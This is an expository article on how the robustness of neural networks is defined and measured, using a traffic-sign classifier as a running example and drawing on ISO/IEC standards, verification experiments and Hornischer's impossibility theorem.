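# Robustness of neural networks: how stability, consistency and resistance to noise, errors and attacks are defined and measured

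## What it means to call a neural network robust

A neural network is a program built from many simple processing units joined by weighted links. Training adjusts the weights until the program can perform a task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Engineers call a network robust if its behaviour stays within stated limits when its inputs, training data or operation change. The change can be accidental, as when fog obscures a photograph, or caused by someone who wants the network to fail. Researchers use "robust" for several properties, and a network can have one without having another. In graph theory, "network robustness" refers instead to whether a set of linked nodes stays connected after some of the nodes are lost.

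### A classifier of traffic signs

A car might use a neural network to identify the traffic signs in pictures from its camera. If each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, then a picture x is a list of 3,072 whole numbers. The network is a function f that turns this list into one score for each kind of sign, and its label for the picture is the kind with the highest score. A program that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier.

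ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the second part of a series by two international standards bodies, describes classifiers in the same terms. The network takes in pixel intensities and outputs a probability for each class, and the most probable class becomes the label. Treating the network as a function makes some questions about it exact. For example, whether the label changes when one pixel changes has a definite answer for a given network and picture. The same document says there are at most 256 to the power 3n possible pictures with n pixels. For the small pictures here, that number has about 7,400 digits, which is far too many pictures to try them all.

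The developers fit the weights on training data, which are labelled pictures. They then measure the network's accuracy on test data, which are labelled pictures not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly. If it labels 9,600 of 10,000 correctly, its accuracy is 96 per cent.

A perturbation is a change to an input or to another part of the system, by chance or on purpose. When it changes a picture x into a picture x′, the difference x′ − x is again a list of 3,072 numbers, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Several norms are in common use, and they can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Brighten every value in the picture by 2, and then, separately, paste on a square of 6 by 6 pixels that shifts each value under it by 150:

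| Measure of size | Slight brightening | Pasted square |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single change (L∞) | 2 | 150 |
| Square root of the summed squares (L2) | about 111 | about 1,559 |
| Number of values that change (L0, loosely called a norm) | 3,072 | 108 |

The square is a much larger change by the first two measures and a much smaller one by the third. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) warns that the results of a robustness analysis depend on the definitions of "small" and "perturbation", and that "small" needs a metric. Once a tester has chosen a norm, the radius, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest perturbation size considered. No norm on pixel values always matches human judgement. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change most of its 3,072 values, but a person would hardly notice.

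If the changes come from an attacker, the tester also needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change. For the car, the tester might assume that the attacker can put stickers on a sign but can't touch the car's computer. The tester would also have to specify whether the attacker knows the network's weights or can only submit pictures and see the resulting labels.

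### "Under any circumstances"

The broadest official definition is in the first part of the standards series, where ISO/IEC (2021) call an AI system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note to the definition, the document deals mainly with changes in the input data, but the wording is broad so that it does not exclude hardware failure and other problems.

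The word "any" makes the sentence unusable as a test. Suppose the road authority swaps the meanings of two signs overnight. The pictures stay the same, but the correct labels change. A fixed classifier gives the same output for the same input, so one that labelled those signs correctly yesterday labels them wrongly today. No fixed classifier can therefore perform well in every circumstance. The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) reach the same conclusion in *Beyond generalization*, using the no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results on the limits of learning methods. They conclude that every model has some conditions of use under which its performance drops. Since every network would fail the test, it cannot distinguish good networks from bad ones.

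The US standards agency NIST, in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), quotes another ISO/IEC definition with the weaker phrase "under a variety of circumstances". This wording doesn't help much, because every network can meet it if the circumstances are mild enough.

The rest of the sentence also leaves details unspecified. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, start from the everyday idea that small changes in the input should cause small changes in the output. They ask what one would need to know to test this, including which changes to consider, which output or measure of performance to use, and how stable it must be. Their examples show that the measure matters. A filter that selects safe videos for children should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it also blocks some harmless films, whereas a shop might accept false alarms from a detector that catches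 most shoplifters. The choice of measure also matters for the traffic-sign classifier. If stop signs make up 2 per cent of the test pictures and fog makes the network miss half of them, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. The network can therefore appear to have "maintained its level of performance" unless testers measure its accuracy on stop signs separately.

The draft third part of the ISO/IEC series (ISO/IEC, 2025) repeats the definition word for word, but adds that several related properties underlie it and requires the assessor to record the intended domain of use and the unusual conditions under study. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) defines robustness relative to circumstances that the engineer specifies in advance. The two approaches differ little in practice, because anyone who tests robustness has to replace "any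 circumstances" with a list or a range.

### Four parts and a formula

Freiesleben and Grote set out which blanks need filling. In ordinary speech, they observe, "robust" applies to a single thing, such as a coffee machine, and the range of situations stays unspoken. They make it explicit. A robustness claim in their sense has four parts:

- the target, which has to stay stable;
- the modifier, which changes;
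- the domain, the range of changes to the modifier that the claim covers;
- the tolerance, the largest deviation of the target that the claim permits.

The target is robust to the modifier if no intervention on the modifier within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, leaving out their subscripts:

for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

T is the target, such as the network's accuracy, in its original state. M is the modifier, such as the density of fog, and m is one setting of M. D is the domain, the set of settings considered. T | do(M = m) is the target after someone sets M to m. The function d measures how far apart the two states of the target are. For accuracies, d can be their difference, and for labels it can be 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't. The tolerance, α, is a number greater than or equal to zero.

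Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 96 per cent in clear air, 95 per cent in fog with 400 metres of visibility, 94 per cent at 200 metres and 89 per cent at 100 metres, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. If the domain includes only the 400-metre and 200-metre settings, the largest drop is 2 points and the network is robust to fog. If the domain also includes the 100-metre setting, the largest drop is 7 points and the same network is not robust. The average drop over the three settings is only about 3.3 points, but the formula requires the drop to be within the tolerance for every m, so one setting that exceeds it is enough to make the network not robust, however rare that setting is. Freiesleben and Grote use this to distinguish robustness from uncertainty estimation, where an unlikely setting counts for less.

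The word "do" comes from the literature on causality, where it means setting a condition rather than observing it. Photographs from foggy days differ from photographs from clear days in more than fog. They may come from other months and other roads, with different signs along them. A tester who compares the two collections measures all these differences at once. To estimate the effect of do(fog), the tester needs the same scenes with and without fog, or a good substitute. A robustness claim is true if the target *would* stay within the tolerance under the intervention, even if nobody carries it out. A handful of tests can therefore refute a claim about a large domain far more easily than establish one.

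Freiesleben and Grote defend talk of causes against the objection that a classifier is a mathematical function whose output simply follows from its input. They reply that in practice people experiment on physical machines that carry out the function, and that a causal description still works for a pure function, even if it is more complex than necessary. The first reply seems stronger, because a fault in a memory chip can change what the car's computer outputs without changing the mathematical function.

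A higher tolerance makes robustness easier to achieve, so demanding applications require a lower one. Freiesleben and Grote contrast a model that supports clinical decisions, where the tolerance should be low, with one that detects e-mails from fraudulent academic publishers. Stability is also not always desirable. A network that labels every picture "stop" has perfectly stable labels but is useless, so they hold that robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already performs well under its training conditions. They also mention saliency maps, which are images meant to highlight what mattered for a model's output. Experiments found some of these maps robust to changes in the model itself, which is a problem if the maps are used to explain the model.

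### One form, four contents

Under the definition, nearly anything in the making and running of a model can be the target or the modifier, as long as the modifier comes earlier in the process than the target. The table shows the four parts of the definition for four things that could go wrong with the traffic-sign classifier. The limits are invented for illustration.

| Change | Target | Modifier | Domain | Tolerance |
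| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticker on a stop sign | The label for a picture of that sign | The surface of the sign | Any sticker covering at most 5 per cent of the sign's face | None: the label must remain "stop" |
| Fog | Accuracy on the test data | Density of fog in the scene | Visibility from unlimited down to 200 metres | A change of 3 percentage points |
| Mislabelled training set | Accuracy, on correctly labelled test data, of the network that training produces | The labels in the training data | Any wrong labels on up to 2 per cent of the training pictures | A change of 1 percentage point |
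| Memory fault | Accuracy on the test data | The stored weights | Any single bit flipped from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 | A change of half a percentage point |

The sentence takes the same form in each row, but each version has to be checked differently. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each allows 32 million single-bit flips, which a tester could in principle try one by one. Two per cent of a training set of 40,000 pictures is 800 pictures, and there are far too many ways to choose and mislabel them to test them all. Each one also requires retraining the network before measuring its accuracy. Fog varies continuously, so the tester has to pick some densities and assume that the results are similar for the ones in between. An attacker may search for the worst sticker design, which a random sample of stickers can easily miss.

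The domain expresses the threat model by limiting what the attacker can do, for example to "any sticker covering at most 5 per cent". The formula does not need to specify what the attacker knows, because a claim about every sticker in the domain covers even the best-informed attacker. The attacker's knowledge becomes important when a tester tries only particular attacks, because an attacker who has to guess may miss the design that defeats the network.

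People have to choose all these limits. Even randomly generated perturbations come from a range that a person defined, and according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, that range only approximates the real phenomena. A network can pass the fog test in the table with artificial fog that looks little like real fog, in which case the claim about artificial fog is true but of little use to the driver.

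### Robust models and robust systems

Much of the research literature fixes two of the four parts in advance, taking predictive performance as the target and the input data as the modifier. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) apply Freiesleben and Grote's account to a single model. They first define a model's robustness as its capacity to sustain stable predictive performance when the input data vary. They find this too vague to assess because it leaves open both the range of the changes and the acceptable loss, so they refine it: a deployed model is robust if variations of the input data, within a specified domain of potential changes, do not degrade its predictive performance below a permitted tolerance level. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) uses nearly the same wording, so this narrow definition is still current.

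In one of Ben Braiek and Khomh's examples, a network trained on traffic signs where snow is rare may meet the same signs in heavy snow. A tester can imitate this obstruction by replacing part of a picture with white pixels. Their definition covers the sticker and the fog but not the mislabelled training set or the memory fault, because neither labels nor stored weights are inputs to the deployed model. It also counts only drops in performance. In Freiesleben and Grote's formula, d is a distance, so a rise in accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent would break a tolerance of 5 points just as an equal fall would. Few engineers would object to such a rise, so counting only drops is more sensible for performance.

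Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define robustness for the whole system rather than the model alone. They call a system with an AI component robust if its behaviour stays within what has been specified as acceptable when its inputs or operating conditions change in relevant ways. The system includes whatever surrounds the model, such as data pipelines, services and infrastructure. This definition covers memory faults, but wrong training labels fit it less obviously, since they are neither an input to the running system nor an operating condition.

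A car and its sign classifier can differ in robustness. If a separate program has to find the sign in the camera's full view and crop it for the classifier, and that program fails in fog, the classifier's own resistance to fog doesn't help. Conversely, a system can be robust even though its classifier is fragile. ISO/IEC accept organisational measures as a way of achieving robustness, such as detecting a perturbation and handing control to an operator. A car that recognises dense fog and returns control to the driver in time may behave acceptably even if its classifier gets half the signs wrong.

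Owotogbe and colleagues also replace the tolerance with a broader acceptance criterion. This can be a maximum permitted change, as in Freiesleben and Grote, or a fixed requirement such as a minimum accuracy, and the choice can change which of two networks passes. Suppose fog lowers network A's accuracy from 99 to 92 per cent and network B's from 91 to 89. Only B passes if the maximum permitted drop is 5 points, while only A passes if the minimum accuracy is 90 per cent. The minimum is probably the better rule for someone in the car, since A reads more signs correctly with or without fog. The permitted drop better shows how sensitive each network is to fog.

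Owotogbe and colleagues also write that robustness is condition-specific, meaning that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness under every other type. Their example is an image classifier that must keep a minimum accuracy under random noise of a stated severity. Blur, fog and changes of lighting need separate tests, because a claim about every m in D does not cover settings outside D. Networks that do well under noise may still tend to do well in fog, but finding out requires measuring both.

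### Whether robustness is one thing

Some evidence suggests that "robustness" is only a label for a set of phenomena with no common structure. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found the notion ill-defined across the literature, with each subfield approaching it differently. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) observes that different communities' understandings of the word "overlap only a little". Tamponi and colleagues report that in computer vision the word has meant both resistance to attacks and performance on held-out test data, while one definition for text classifiers concerns how much the words of a text can change before the prediction changes. Freiesleben and Grote add that three of the field's most influential textbooks have no index entry for robustness.

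They nevertheless reject the umbrella view. They argue that much of the disorder comes from different purposes, since attacks are a central concern in self-driving cars but irrelevant to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Their main reply is to apply the four-part definition to one type of robustness after another, including cases far from image noise, such as a loan model whose applicants learn to game it, so that its predictions change the data it later receives. If one definition fits all these types, they share a structure. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) supports a similar conclusion for classifiers. It attributes the differences between definitions mainly to what people want the word to capture, and less to conflicting theories or findings, and it offers a single framework for specifying the definitions.

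The reply shows that the phenomena share a structure, but not that they have much else in common. The four-part form also fits a coffee machine, so the fact that it fits both fog and stickers is no reason to expect the two kinds of failure to have the same cause or remedy. A defender of the umbrella view could accept the whole definition and still hold that a score for one kind of robustness predicts nothing about another. Conceptual analysis can't settle that question, and the answer may well differ between pairs of changes.

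## Stability of the output when the input changes

After choosing which input changes to test, such as small changes to pixel values, a tester must also define what counts as a stable output. The traffic-sign classifier's label is the one with the highest score, so it can stay the same when all the scores change a lot, or switch after a tiny change if the top two scores are nearly equal. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues compared four definitions of stability that researchers use in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021). They worked out which definitions imply which, then trained networks to satisfy one and tested them on others.

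### Four definitions

Let x be the original picture, y its correct label and f(x) the network's list of scores. Each definition places a condition on every picture x′ within a distance ε of x. Mathematicians call this set the ε-ball around x, whatever its shape.

| Definition | Condition on every x′ in the ball | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ | The scores move by at most δ |
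| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ | The scores move at most L times as far as the picture |
| Classification robustness | The highest score in f(x′) is that of y | The label is correct throughout the ball |
| Strong classification robustness | The score of y in f(x′) is above η | The correct class keeps a minimum score |

The tester chooses the numbers δ (delta), L and η (eta). Standard robustness lets the scores change by up to a fixed δ, while Lipschitz robustness lets them change by up to L times the size of the perturbation. If L is 10, the scores may change by up to 1 when the picture changes by 0.1, but only by up to 0.1 when it changes by 0.01. Strong classification robustness is designed for training. Training uses slopes to adjust the weights, and a label has no useful slope because it jumps from one class to another. The score of the correct class changes gradually,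 so training can push it above the threshold η.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = Lε, because every input in the ball is within ε of x. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the output changes by the square root of the input's distance from x. Within a radius of 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.1, so it meets the standard definition with δ = 0.1. At a distance of 0.0001, the output changes by 0.01, which is 100 times the change in the input. This ratio grows without limit as the input approaches x, so no finite L satisfies the Lipschitz definition.

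Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and the threshold η is above one half, because a class with more than half the probability must have the highest score. With a lower threshold, such as 0.4, the correct class could meet the threshold with 0.42 while another class scores 0.45. The converse does not hold when η is above one half, since the correct class can have the highest score with only 0.4 if two other classes have 0.3 each.

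Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues imagine a handwritten digit that a network gives a 51 per cent chance of being a 7. If a slight change to the image raises that figure to 91 per cent, the score moves by 40 points but the label stays the same. If a slight change lowers it to 49 per cent, the score moves by only 2 points but the label becomes 9. With a tolerance of 10 points, standard robustness rules out the first change and permits the second, while classification robustness does the opposite. Casadio and colleagues think standard robustness is the better criterion in both cases, because a network ought to be unsure about an ambiguous digit.

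Their further claim, that the definitions agree about pictures on which the network is confident, is true in only one direction. If the highest score leads the runner-up by more than 2δ and no score moves by more than δ, the label can't change. But the label can also stay the same when the highest score falls from 95 to 60 per cent, which breaks a tolerance of 10 points.

### Training for one property and testing another

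Casadio and colleagues trained networks on photographs of ten kinds of German traffic sign and on pictures of ten kinds of clothing. For each collection, they trained one network in the ordinary way and others with an added penalty for violating one of the definitions. Then they ran Marabou, a program that tries to prove that a property holds throughout a ball, on 200 test pictures. The radius was 0.1 in the L∞ norm (pixel values in such experiments usually run from 0 to 1), with δ = 10, L = 10 and η = 0.52. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each property held.

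| Property tested | Pictures | Ordinary training | Trained for strong classification robustness | Trained for standard robustness | Trained for Lipschitz robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification robustness | Traffic signs | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Classification robustness | Clothing | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| Standard robustness | Traffic signs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
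| Standard robustness | Clothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |

No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness for any picture. Casadio and colleagues say that checking this property is not yet feasible for programs such as Marabou, so this result may reflect the limits of the program as well as those of the networks.

Training for Lipschitz robustness produced far more standard robustness than training for standard robustness did. The researchers conclude that one should train for the stronger property to verify the weaker one. But the comparison was uneven. With L = 10 and a radius of 0.1, the Lipschitz training target limited score changes to 1, while the standard training target allowed changes of up to 10, the same limit as the test. A network trained for standard robustness with δ = 1 might have done just as well, but the experiments did not include one.

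Training for strong classification robustness hardly improved classification robustness, although the first implies the second when networks output probabilities. These networks output scores between −100 and 100 because Marabou could not handle the usual conversion to probabilities. A network could therefore score "stop" above 0.52 and still score "yield" at 40, so the result is no evidence against the implication.

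The traffic-sign network with Lipschitz training had standard robustness on 97 per cent of the pictures and classification robustness on 4.5 per cent. A change of 10 in the scores is harmless if the highest score leads by 50, but it can change the label if the lead is 5. A developer can improve standard robustness alone by dividing all the scores by 10, which makes every change ten times smaller but alters no label. A value of δ therefore means little unless the tester also reports how far apart the scores are.

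The researchers also searched the balls for violations with an attack algorithm instead of a proof. Training for strong classification robustness did not help against attacks on standard robustness, and training for standard robustness helped similarly little against attacks on the correct class's score. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) cites the earlier work for the conclusion that training for one kind of robustness need not produce another, but the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation. The networks that Marabou checked had only 30 units in their hidden layer, so the percentages are no guide to large networks, though the logical relations hold for networks of any size. Standard robustness remains a common example in work on verification, and *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type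 Theory* (2026) repeats the observation that even the most accurate networks fail it.

### Margin, slope and distance to the boundary

The margin is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. The label changes when the margin falls below zero, so how large a perturbation must be to change the label depends on the size of the margin and how fast it can fall. A function's Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, measures how fast the function can change. It is the smallest number K for which the function's values at any two inputs differ by at most K times the distance between those inputs. If the margin at x is m and its Lipschitz constant is K, the label can't change within a distance of m/K from x.

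A linear example shows how the size of the input change needed to change the label depends on the norm. Suppose an input has two values, x₁ and x₂, and the margin is 3x₁ + 4x₂ plus a constant. The margin at the current input is 2, so an attacker has to lower it by 2 to change the label.

In the L2 norm, the most efficient change is proportional to the weights, (3, 4). A change of size r lowers the margin by at most r times the L2 norm of the weights, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Since the margin is 2, the distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. The change (−0.24, −0.32) has size 0.4 and lowers the margin by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, so it reaches the boundary exactly.

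In the L∞ norm, a change of size r can lower both values by r at once. This lowers the margin by 3r + 4r = 7r, so the distance to the boundary is 2/7, or about 0.29.

For the same network, input and radius of 0.3, the label is stable to changes within the L2 ball but not to those within the L∞ ball. Every change within the L2 ball leaves a margin of at least 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, while a change within the L∞ ball can reduce the margin to 2 − 2.1 = −0.1.

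The gap between norms widens with the number of values in the input. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture by r is a change of size r in L∞ and about 55r in L2. Without a norm, a radius therefore gives almost no information about which changes a claim covers. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) describes a classification problem for which a small classifier can be robust if its developers know the measure of distance before training, but no small classifier can be if someone picks the measure afterwards.

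If the margin m is a linear function of the input with slope K, the distance to the boundary is exactly m/K. Real networks are not linear, and their steepest slope is hard to compute. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead uses an upper bound on the slope, the product of the most that each layer can stretch its input. If two layers can stretch by factors of 5 and 8, the whole network can stretch by at most 40. With 40 as K, a margin of 2 guarantees that the label stays the same for any change smaller than 2/40 = 0.05. This proof for a single input is called a certificate. The guaranteed distance may be much smaller than the true one, because the second layer may barely respond in the direction that the first stretches most.

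### Noise and informative change

The standards bodies use a different vocabulary for similar ideas. ISO/IEC (2023) define four terms:

- Stability is the extent to which a network's output remains the same when its inputs change. For example, a tester may ask whether the label "stop" survives dirt on the lens.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the inputs change, such as how far the dirt lowers the score for "stop".
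- Relevance ranks the inputs by their impact on the output. It might reveal that the trees behind a sign affected the label more than the sign itself.
- Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment. A tester might ask whether a car that acts on the labels can end up in a junction without having braked.

A stability property can be posed as a closed question, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or as an open question, such as how large the stable domain is. In the linear example, the closed question is whether the label stays the same within a radius of 0.3. The open question is how large the radius can be, and the answer is anything below 0.4 in the L2 norm or below 2/7 in the L∞ norm.

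The draft third part of the series brings the terms closer to the mathematical definitions. ISO/IEC describe stability as an output that does not vary at all under a given perturbation, which for a classifier means a constant label. Sensitivity concerns whether outputs stay within a neighbourhood, much as in standard robustness. In one of their examples, adding a positive phrase to a text should not lower a program's confidence that the text is positive by more than a set threshold. For relevance, they warn that a person has to interpret the results for one input at a time, so the conclusions are subjective and may not apply to other inputs. Reachability requires a coherent sequence of inputs rather than separate ones. A wrong label in one of thirty video frames may do no harm, while the same error in all thirty could send a self-driving car through a junction.

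In the 2022 draft of the second part, ISO/IEC distinguish stability from sensitivity by the type of change. Stability means not responding to noise, and sensitivity means responding to informative changes, so the two are compatible even though they look like opposites. The published version has a note that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when the changes are informative. This contradicts the definition just above the note and is probably a slip.

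The size of a change to an input does not determine whether its meaning changes. Closing the left side of the 3 on a "30" sign turns it into "80". In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, this might alter a dozen pixels, or 36 of the 3,072 colour values, while a slight brightening alters all the values but leaves the number on the sign the same. For text, the radius (the largest change allowed) can be meaningless. Programs often represent a sentence as a list of numbers, and Flinkow and colleagues point out that the other lists within the radius may not correspond to any valid sentence.

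ISO/IEC recommend stability checks for domains where the tester already knows that the correct answer stays much the same when the input changes. They advise against using these checks for chaotic systems, where tiny input changes correctly lead to different outcomes, unless the purpose is to compare networks with each other.

### Too much stability

A network that labels every picture "stop" and gives every picture the same scores meets the standard definition with δ = 0 and the Lipschitz definition with L = 0, at any radius. It fails classification robustness on every picture that does not show a stop sign, because that definition requires the correct label.

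Casadio and colleagues point out a drawback of including the correct label. If a network is stable around a picture but labels it wrongly, a penalty based on the correct label applies as though the network were unstable. They recommend comparing the network's output for the changed picture with its output for the original during training, so that accuracy and stability remain separate goals. That makes sense, but the tester then has to report accuracy next to stability, or a constant network, which gives the same output for every input, will score best.

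Classification robustness uses the correct label of the original picture, even if the perturbation changes what the sign means and makes that label wrong. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* distinguishes definitions that only require the label to stay constant within the ball from definitions that refer to a true label. The next table applies two such tests to a "30" sign that the network originally labels correctly.

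| Change to the sign | Correct label afterwards | Network's label afterwards | Test: same label as before | Test: correct label for the changed sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A spot of mud | 30 | 80 | Fails | Fails |
| The 3 repainted as an 8 | 80 | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| The 3 repainted as an 8 | 80 | 80 | Fails | Passes |

The same-label test gives the wrong result for both repainted signs. It passes the network that kept the old label and fails the one that correctly changed it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also describes a compromise, which counts a change as adversarial only if the network's label changes while the correct label does not. Under this definition the second network passes, but so does the first, despite its error.

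*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calls a changed input over-robust if the classifier keeps the original label even though the correct label has changed. The paper proves that a classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, although it may have over-robust inputs. Counting over-robust inputs can therefore distinguish between two classifiers that resist attacks equally well when only one has learned the true boundary between the classes.

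To count such inputs, the tester needs the correct label of every picture in the ball, and there are too many to label by hand. Testers therefore usually choose a radius ε small enough that they can assume the correct label stays the same. This assumption fails if a picture of a "30" sign and a picture of an "80" sign are no more than 2ε apart. The picture halfway between them is then within ε of both, so classification robustness around both originals would require it to have two labels. Leino and colleagues prove more generally that if a network's labels are stable within ε around two inputs and the labels differ, the inputs are more than 2ε apart.

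### From one input to every input

Each of the four definitions concerns the ball around one picture. ISO/IEC call such properties local. Their example is a picture of a car that keeps its label under every rotation of up to 5 degrees. The guarantee does not extend to other pictures in the test data or to those given to the network in use.

The local radius can vary greatly within one data set. In *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) train a simple classifier on five numbers, with 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 and 1.0 in class 1. It labels all five correctly and places the boundary at about 0.695. The label of 0.4 stays the same under any change smaller than about 0.29, but a change of less than 0.006 can flip the label of 0.7, a difference that accuracy on the five points does not measure.

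A global property covers all permitted inputs. Such properties are practical when each input value has a clear meaning. Flinkow and colleagues describe ten well-known properties for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose inputs include speed, distance and angle. If another aircraft is dangerously near, the network must not advise "clear of conflict", though it may recommend any of several turns. This rule bounds the inputs and forbids one output, but it does not require neighbouring inputs to get the same output.

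For pictures, no comparable rule on single pixel values is available. Requiring the local definition to hold everywhere is an obvious alternative, but it is mathematically unworkable. Izza and Marques-Silva state it as a possible definition of global robustness, under which any two inputs within ε of each other must have the same label.

### Hornischer's theorem

Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that if the inputs are connected, a behaviour can be robust everywhere with a fixed radius only if it is trivial, meaning that the network shows it on every input or on none. A behaviour is anything a network may or may not do with an input, such as labelling it "stop". It is robust everywhere with radius ε > 0 if, whenever the network shows it on an input, the network also shows it on every input closer than ε. Inputs are connected if any input can be changed continuously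 into any other, passing only through permitted inputs.

The proof is easiest to follow when the inputs are the numbers from 0 to 1. Here 0 represents a clear picture of a stop sign, 1 represents a clear picture of a yield sign, and the numbers between represent a gradual change from one to the other. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the network labels 0 "stop". The proof uses the chain of inputs 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and so on up to 1.

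1. The label of 0 is "stop", and 0.05 is closer to 0 than 0.1. Robustness at 0 therefore makes the label of 0.05 "stop".
2. Since the label of 0.05 is "stop", it has to be robust there too. That makes the label of 0.10 "stop".
3. The same step works at every link. After twenty steps the chain arrives at 1, so the network labels the yield sign "stop".

A smaller radius only requires a longer chain. For any radius ε, steps of 1/N are short enough if N is a whole number greater than 1/ε. Hornischer makes the same kind of argument for a space of pictures, cutting the continuous path from one picture to another into steps shorter than ε.

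Hornischer's argument requires only that the pictures along the path be realistic, so they need not be blends of a stop sign and a yield sign, which may never occur on the road. Hornischer finds it plausible, though not certain, that such paths exist. For example, a camera that turns slowly from one sign to another records only real scenes. The argument also applies to digital pictures, which consist of whole numbers and can't change continuously, because, as Hornischer notes, it needs only a chain of similar inputs. Such a chain always exists if every possible picture is permitted and the radius is larger than one step of brightness.

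The theorem shows only that a network cannot be robust at every input. If the boundary between the labels is at 0.5 and ε is 0.1, inputs between 0.4 and 0.6 fail, and the labels are robust on the other four fifths of the interval. If ε is 0.01, the failing part is only one fiftieth of the interval. A network can therefore be robust on almost every picture that a car encounters.

The basic fact was not new in 2026. Leino and colleagues had already observed that unless a model is degenerate, some points are arbitrarily close to a boundary. Hornischer's main result is more general and needs no measure of distance at all, only some notion of "similar inputs". It starts from four principles:

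- If a network shows a behaviour robustly on an input, it shows it on that input.
- Every trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- If a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- If a behaviour is trustworthy, so is the fact that similar inputs can't trick the network into it.

Together, these principles imply that there is no boundary between inputs with a trustworthy behaviour and inputs without it. If there were one, a similar input could trick the network into the behaviour at the boundary, so the "can't trick" property would be absent there. The last principle makes that property trustworthy, so the third principle requires an input on which it is *robustly* absent. The behaviour would be absent on that input and on all similar ones, yet some similar input would have to show it, which is a contradiction.

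Anyone who accepts the first two principles and wants non-trivial behaviour therefore has to reject the third or the fourth. The third seems easier to give up for resistance to tricks. The inputs on which a network can be tricked lie along boundaries, and a boundary can be so thin that every input on it has at least one neighbour off it.

### Ways around the theorem

The chain breaks if there is a gap between the classes that contains no permitted inputs. Suppose the permitted inputs are only those from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. With ε = 0.1, no step can cross the gap, so the network can label one side "stop" and the other "yield" and be robust on both. If perturbed inputs may land inside the gap, it has to be wider than 2ε, as in the result of Leino and colleagues. Clean photographs of different signs may well be this far apart, but a sign half covered by snow may lie between them, and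 Hornischer notes that for some tasks a clean separation is impossible. This solution gives no guarantee for inputs in the gap and depends on such inputs not occurring in practice.

Hornischer also considers letting the radius vary with the input, requiring only that it be above zero. If the network labels every number below 0.5 "stop", then 0.499 has a radius of 0.001, and 0.499999 has a radius of one millionth. The result is the same under all the usual norms, so the conflict between 0.4 and 0.29 in the linear example disappears. But the requirement is far too easy to meet. If a network's score changes continuously with the input and it answers "stop" whenever the score exceeds 0.9, an input that scores 0.901 will still score above 0.9 after a small enough change, so the answer counts as robust. Hornischer points out that every such network passes, however badly it was trained. A minimum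 radius would exclude the useless cases, but the theorem would then apply again.

Even this weak requirement can't hold at every input. The input 0.5 must also have a label. If that label is "yield", there are inputs labelled "stop" arbitrarily close to it, so the label changes within any radius of 0.5, however small.

A probabilistic definition requires most similar inputs, rather than all of them, to share the behaviour. Suppose the network labels inputs below 0.5 "stop", similar inputs are spread evenly within 0.1 of the original, and more than 70 per cent of them must have that label. The input 0.45 passes because 75 per cent of its neighbours are below 0.5, although it would fail the fixed-radius test. The input 0.47 still fails, with 65 per cent. In this example, the strip of failing inputs near the boundary is narrower than under the fixed-radius test.

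Hornischer constructs a non-trivial behaviour that is robust everywhere in the probabilistic sense, but the example has only two possible inputs. He regards the approach as a promising start rather than a solution. One weakness is that an attacker can pick a neighbour with the wrong label, and in the case of 0.45 a quarter of the neighbours have one. Another is that two behaviours may each hold for 75 per cent of the neighbours while both hold together for only 50 per cent.

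Leino and colleagues let a network abstain by adding an extra output that means "no reliable answer". Their global definition requires that two inputs within ε of each other never receive two different ordinary labels, though either may receive the extra output. On the interval, the network could answer "stop" below 0.45, abstain from 0.45 to 0.55, and answer "yield" above 0.55. Any two inputs with different ordinary labels are then more than 0.1 apart.

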